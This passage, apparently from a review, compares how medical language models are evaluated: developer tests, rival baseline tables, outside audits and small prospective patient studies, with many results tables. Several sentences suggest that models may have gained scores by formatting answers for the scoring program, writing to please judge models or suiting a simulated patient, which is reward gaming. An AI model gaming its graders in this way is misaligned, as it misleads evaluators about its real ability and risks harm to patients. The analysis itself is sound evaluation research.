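In an outside audit, the testers compare only models that are not their own. For *CLExEval* (2026), Ajmal, Roy and colleagues had clinicians score the reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1 and GPT-4o-mini. For *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared 11 models. Auditors can still make technical mistakes or compare models that differ in too many ways.

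A prospective clinical study recruits real patients and then records how the model performs. Only this kind of study tests a model where people would use it, but developers can also run one on their own model. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their own model, DoctorAgent-RL, on 20 patients, so the study is realistic but not independent.

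| Kind of test | Model and source | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test and judge | Baichuan-M3, Baichuan | Hallucination rate of 3.5% |
| Developer's test with blinded clinicians | ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues | Clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases |
| Rival's baseline table | HuatuoGPT-o1, *G3PO* | 24.2% on MedQA |
| Outside audit | HuatuoGPT-o1, Ajmal and colleagues | Clinicians' average score of 0.699, against 0.867 for GPT-4o-mini |
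| Outside audit | Baichuan-M3, Warner and colleagues | Level with its starting model on exam-type tasks, ahead on open-ended ones |
| Outside audit | Four medical models, Kim and colleagues | Median of 51.3% hallucination-free responses, against 76.6% for general models |
| Prospective study, run by the developer | DoctorAgent-RL, Feng and colleagues | Exact diagnosis in 70% of 20 patients |

### HuatuoGPT-o1 in other people's tables

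The accuracy figures in *G3PO*, in percent, show why a rival's baseline needs a second look.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Pro, health | MMLU-Pro, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.8 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion | 24.2 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| AlphaMed, 7 billion | 60.8 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| The same Qwen model after GRPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 71.7 |
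| The same Qwen model after G3PO | 65.8 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 74.1 |

HuatuoGPT-o1 has the second-best biology score in the table, so its chance-level MedQA score probably means that the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. Warner and colleagues noticed that small models and medically fine-tuned models were especially prone to ignoring formatting instructions, so they wrote a more forgiving program. Xu and colleagues, who had no competing model, measured an average accuracy of 55% for HuatuoGPT-o1 over four datasets, which is far above chance, though not directly comparable with a MedQA score.

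HuatuoGPT-o1, another rival model, had the same problem in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which gave it one worked example and asked it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did not follow the required template, and its fluent reasoning contradicted the medical definition it was supposed to apply. Its predictions were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Llama 3, an older general model of the same size. Both models detected sepsis poorly, with F1 scores of 0.204 for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 0.231 for Llama 3.

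Chen, Zhang and Cai also compared HuatuoGPT-o1 with GPT-4o while testing MedAgent-R1. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 4.05 out of 5 for medical correctness and 3.28 for factual support, while GPT-4o scored 4.82 and 4.25. GPT-4o could search repeatedly before answering, which would help most with factual support.

Unreadable answers are a problem for a hospital that wants to connect a model to its software, but they are weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge. The original 72.6% could still be correct, but these figures show that it depends on a way of prompting the model and reading its answers that other researchers didn't reproduce.

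*G3PO* is more informative about GRPO itself because it trained the same Qwen model both ways. Ordinary GRPO on about 23,500 exam questions raised the average over the four tests from 60.0% to 62.7%. This 2.7-point gain is much smaller than the 10.6 points AlphaMed's developers reported for their smaller model, though they started from a different model and used other tests.

The G3PO method raised the average to 65.2%. It ranks the responses to each question, first by whether the answer is right and then by Med-PRM's score for the reasoning. The advantage depends only on the rank:

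advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 ÷ (number of responses − 1)

Of the eight answers to the mountain sickness question, two are right and explain acetazolamide correctly, and two are right but give a false explanation involving beta receptors. If Med-PRM prefers the true explanation, the first two share rank 1.5 and get +1.71 each, while the other two share rank 3.5 and get +0.57 each. The four wrong answers get −1.14 each if they tie. G3PO would then reinforce the true explanation three times as strongly as the false one, but it would still reinforce the false one, which MedAgent-R1's gate would have discouraged.

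### When the model has to write a list

Doctors usually consider several possible diagnoses, but most verifiers reward a single answer. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on exam questions can also produce a ranked list of answers. They work at a Thai technology company and a Bangkok medical school, and they trained competing models as part of the same project, so their study is more independent than a rival developer's results table but less independent than an outside audit.

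They took questions from four exams and had a language model rewrite those that made sense without answer options. Each model answered in three formats: an option letter, a short answer and a ranked list. For the last two, a judge model decided whether an answer matched the reference. The list score counts the right answer anywhere on the list, and the ranked score gives it 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. All scores below are percentages, averaged over the exams.

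| Model | Option letter | Short answer | List | List, ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 33.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7 billion | 17.8 | 3.8 | 35.7 | 27.6 |
| m1, 7 billion | 39.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| AlphaMed, 7 billion | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 37.1 | 43.2 | 53.3 | 38.7 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 49.0 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
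| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 49.2 | 68.5 | 58.9 |

HuatuoGPT-o1, m1 and AlphaMed all started from the Qwen model in the first row. Of these, m1 learned only by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. MedGemma is Google's medical version of its open Gemma models.

AlphaMed, which was rewarded for choosing the correct option letter, scored far below its starting model when it had to write a short answer or a list. Something other than the letter rewards, in its training or prompting, must explain the drop, because Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the Qwen model with letter rewards on the same questions and it lost nothing in the other formats. Their version scored 39.3% with letters, 46.3% with short answers and 40.1% with lists. When they asked AlphaMed to reason step by step, its short-answer score rose from 9.5% to 24.5%.

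HuatuoGPT-o1's 3.8% is even stranger, because its verifier rewarded short answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that the model often didn't follow the required format and wrote answers that their program couldn't parse. They describe it as trained only by imitation, but it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

The letter scores have a similar problem. The starting Qwen model scored 13.4%, worse than guessing, but *G3PO* reports 54% to 69% for the same model on its four exams. A model that appears to gain 25 points over that score may have learned mainly to put its answer letter where the scoring program looks for it.

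The list scores also need careful interpretation because a longer list has more chances to include the right answer. The smaller MedGemma model scored higher than the larger one on lists, but its lists averaged 95 entries, while the larger model's averaged about three. The larger model did better on the ranked score.

Most of the models did better with lists than with short answers, because their lists included the reference answer but ranked something else first. For example, a model that answers "ibuprofen" to the mountain sickness question may have acetazolamide second on its list. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also altered MedQA so that questions had several valid answers, and found that models could recognize valid answers even when they missed the exam's reference answer.

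A Qwen model rewarded directly for its lists, using the ranked score, included the right answer in 61.6% of them, but it scored 18.2% when answering with option letters, and its lists grew to 17 entries. When a judge model replaced exact matching in the reward, the lists were almost as accurate (60.9%) and averaged 4.5 entries. A verifier that accepts synonyms may reduce the reward gained from listing every variant of a name.

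### Medical models against general ones

Kim and colleagues measured hallucination rather than exam accuracy. They tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks in medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. The difference has a plausible range of 18.7 to 31.3 points. According to their statistical test, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general and a medical model.

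Asking for written reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%, while medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, so a claim checker could miss many of these errors. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom nearly 92% had encountered medical hallucinations and about 85% thought they could harm patients.

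Written reasoning doesn't help on every test. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, prompting models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores, by almost 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on option letters. That study measured accuracy under strict format rules, so part of the loss may again come from unreadable answers. Kim and colleagues think that written reasoning lets a model check itself. Their result is consistent with that, but reasoning can improve an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

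They also conclude that safety comes from broad training and strong reasoning rather than from specializing in medicine. Their comparison can't show this, because models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma differ in size, training data, age and much else besides medical training. Even if medical training were to blame, the comparison couldn't show whether the problem was imitation, a verifier's rewards or the choice of medical texts. Only before-and-after experiments, such as those with MedAgent-R1 and Clinical-R1, can show that.

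*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. It likewise warns that this isn't evidence against medical fine-tuning, since the general models were also newer or larger.

Medical training looks better when a medical model is compared with the general model it was built from. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma's developers had three physicians rate the answers to each question. The physicians judged 15.4% of the smaller MedGemma model's responses inaccurate, against 18.5% for the general Gemma model of the same size. Warner and colleagues, who built neither, ranked models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beats the others. MedGemma's win rate was 0.378 against Gemma's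 0.321 at 4 billion parameters, and 0.502 against 0.461 at 27 billion.

A medical model can also come close to a larger general one in a narrow field. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%. MedGemma was especially good at naming specific disorders but scored 81.7% on treatment plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. Medical training probably helps a model of a given size, but switching to a newer and larger general model usually helps more. The MedGemma results don't show how much of the benefit of medical training came from reinforcement learning.

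### An outside look at Baichuan-M3

Baichuan-M3 is the best model to test independently because its developers made the most specific claim about false statements. Warner and colleagues compared it with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they identify as its starting point.

| Model | Win rate, exam-type tasks | Win rate, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 0.603 | 0.516 |
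| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 0.639 |

Baichuan's training made no clear difference on exam-type tasks but helped on open-ended ones, where M3 came third behind two OpenAI models. This fits the training, which used rubrics to reward open-ended responses. Language models also judged the open-ended tasks here, so M3 may have gained partly by writing in a way that such judges score highly. The developers reported that M3 beat GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, but GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead in this broader set of open-ended tests.

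Warner and colleagues didn't repeat Baichuan's check of individual claims, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 3.5% hallucination rate. The results also can't show what the fact check contributed, because M3's training differed from Qwen3's in many other ways.

### Where the leading general models stand

The benchmark *MedBench v5* (June 2026) shows a wide gap between general and medical models. The averages below cover seven of its tasks, including writing medical records and summaries.

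| Model | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 73.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | General, open | 71.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 70.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion parameters | Medical | 57.2 |
| HuatuoGPT, 72 billion parameters | Medical | 56.2 |
| MedReason, 8 billion parameters | Medical | 46.4 |

The four general models scored within three points of one another and at least 13 points above the medical models. MedGemma scored slightly higher than a HuatuoGPT model 18 times its size, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. HuatuoGPT was competitive with the general models only on the summary task, where it scored 74.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 71.9. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may score higher.

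The gap also appears in other languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages. They used four medical exams and two sets of questions about whether one statement follows from another, a skill that grounding also requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 77.25%, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini at 77.22%. GPT-5 scored 75.98%, but its reasoning was set to the minimum.

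Only three of the 44 open models scored above 70%: gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. All three are general models, and none of the specialized medical models in the open group scored that high. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Yang and colleagues weren't entirely disinterested, because they also trained their own multilingual models, with up to 8 billion parameters. However, the highest scores they reported went to other companies' models.

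### Clinicians reading HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning

Ajmal and colleagues took 40 reports of rare diseases and made five versions of each: the full case, one without the name of the disease, one without the strongest clue, one without the two strongest clues, and one with only a vague outline. Clinicians then scored the responses of HuatuoGPT-o1 and GPT-4o-mini from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the diagnosis, the use of evidence and the clarity of the writing.

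HuatuoGPT-o1 averaged 0.699, compared with 0.867 for GPT-4o-mini. The gap was largest for weighing alternative diagnoses, where HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 0.552 because it often settled early on one wrong disease. In one case, a newborn had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning included signs of this, but its answer put the blockage in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The clinicians gave the diagnosis 0, but automated judges gave it full marks.

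GPT-4o-mini wasn't reliable either. Its diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5% as the cases included fewer clues, yet its writing still scored 0.881 for communication in the vaguest cases. Some fall in accuracy is unavoidable when evidence is missing, but the danger is that a reader would hardly notice it from the writing.

In the audit, Ajmal and colleagues also tested four models as judges, asking them to grade 142 responses that the clinicians had scored 0.25 or lower. Each judge saw the full case, the clinicians' scoring guide and the correct diagnosis.

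| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion parameters | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion parameters | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

The totals differ because two judges sometimes gave no valid score. HuatuoGPT-o1 approved every failure it graded, which makes it useless as a verifier. But Llama 3.1, the model it started from, already approved almost nine in ten failures, so most of this problem was probably there before the medical training.

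These rates are much worse than the 94.5% accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o as HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and it only had to compare two answers. Ajmal and colleagues' judges read the entire chain of thought and graded several qualities, so persuasive reasoning could more easily mislead them. Verifiers that grade explanations have a task more like that of these judges than GPT-4o's.

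The audit covers only 40 cases, which the clinicians picked partly for their complexity. It also compares two whole models, so it can't show how reinforcement learning affected HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning.

### ResidencyRL and its simulated patients

Among the developers' studies, ResidencyRL provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a medical model. It trains Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent and capable model, and compares its performance before and after. It also scores whole consultations, in which the model has to ask questions to find out what is wrong with the patient.

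Another Gemini model plays the patient. In one case, a 33-year-old woman named Wendi has swollen lips and suspects an allergy. She is polite but says little. If the policy asks about medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", but she names it only if asked directly. The name matters because ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause this swelling, and a policy that settles on an allergy too soon would miss the cause.

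Liévin and colleagues generated 57,000 such cases. Some are routine, some have a crucial hidden fact, and others involve a patient who is difficult or tries to manipulate the model. A consultation can include up to 60 messages and eight actions, such as writing notes. A scoring model grades the consultation on diagnosis, treatment, screening questions, communication, documentation and style, and deducts points for safety failures. GRPO uses the total score as the reward.

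| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated at least 4 out of 5, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Quality of the treatment plan, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 4.52 |
| Response to the patient's emotions | 2.63 | 3.06 |
| Treatment reasoning over several visits | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Communication over several visits | 83.7% | 92.2% |

In the adversarial cases, inadequate diagnoses fell from 19% to 12%, and the model missed warning signs 31% less often. The last two rows come from a separate benchmark that Google built for an earlier system. The trained model also improved on cancer cases, although its training included none.

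In the blinded comparison, which is the best part of the evidence, clinicians preferred the trained model's overall performance in 87.6% of the 97 cases. Given the number of cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. They preferred its information gathering in 90.7% of cases and its treatment plan in 75.3%, so the training seems to have improved the model's thoroughness more than its advice. Preferences don't measure the number of false statements, however, and clinicians could prefer a more thorough consultation even if it contained an error that the other one avoided.

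Simulation also leaves out much of medicine. Wendi knows the name of her pill and gives it when asked, whereas a real patient may forget it or name the wrong one. Nobody examines the patient or finds out a month later whether the treatment worked. The policy and the simulated patient are both Gemini models, so the policy may have learned to ask questions in a way that suits this simulator. The policy also improved on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two simulated benchmarks that the training didn't use, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation for its gains. Liévin and colleagues themselves say the model still needs prospective testing in real clinical work.

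### Tests with real patients

Feng and colleagues' DoctorAgent-RL has had such a test, though a very small one. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 consultations and then trained it with GRPO against a simulated patient. The reward for accuracy was

reward = 5 × (word overlap with the right diagnosis + word overlap with the right recommendation)

The team used a program to measure the overlap, hoping to prevent reward hacking. By this measure, "heart attack" has no overlap with "myocardial infarction", so it would earn nothing for the diagnosis. The policy also received 1 point for each question the simulated patient answered and lost 2 for each one the patient refused to answer. None of these rewards depends on whether the policy's explanations are true.

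Twenty real patients, from their twenties to their eighties, consulted the model online about their own health problems, which covered 15 common types of disease. Evaluators scored the conversations and judged that the model's diagnosis exactly matched the true one in 14 cases. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Feng and colleagues describe no comparison group, so the test can't show whether the untrained model, a general model or a doctor would have done better. They acknowledge that the sample is small, but 20 patients are too few to support their claim that the result is "powerful evidence" that the model works in real clinical settings.

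Google's AMIE, an earlier system for medical conversations, has also been tested with real patients. Liévin and colleagues cite a prospective 2026 study that found its conversations safe and its clinical reasoning promising. But AMIE's developers trained it to imitate good examples from its own simulated consultations, so that study doesn't test reinforcement learning with a verifier. Among the GRPO-trained consultation systems that Liévin and colleagues review, they describe only DoctorAgent-RL as tested with real patients, and that test was neither randomized nor independent.
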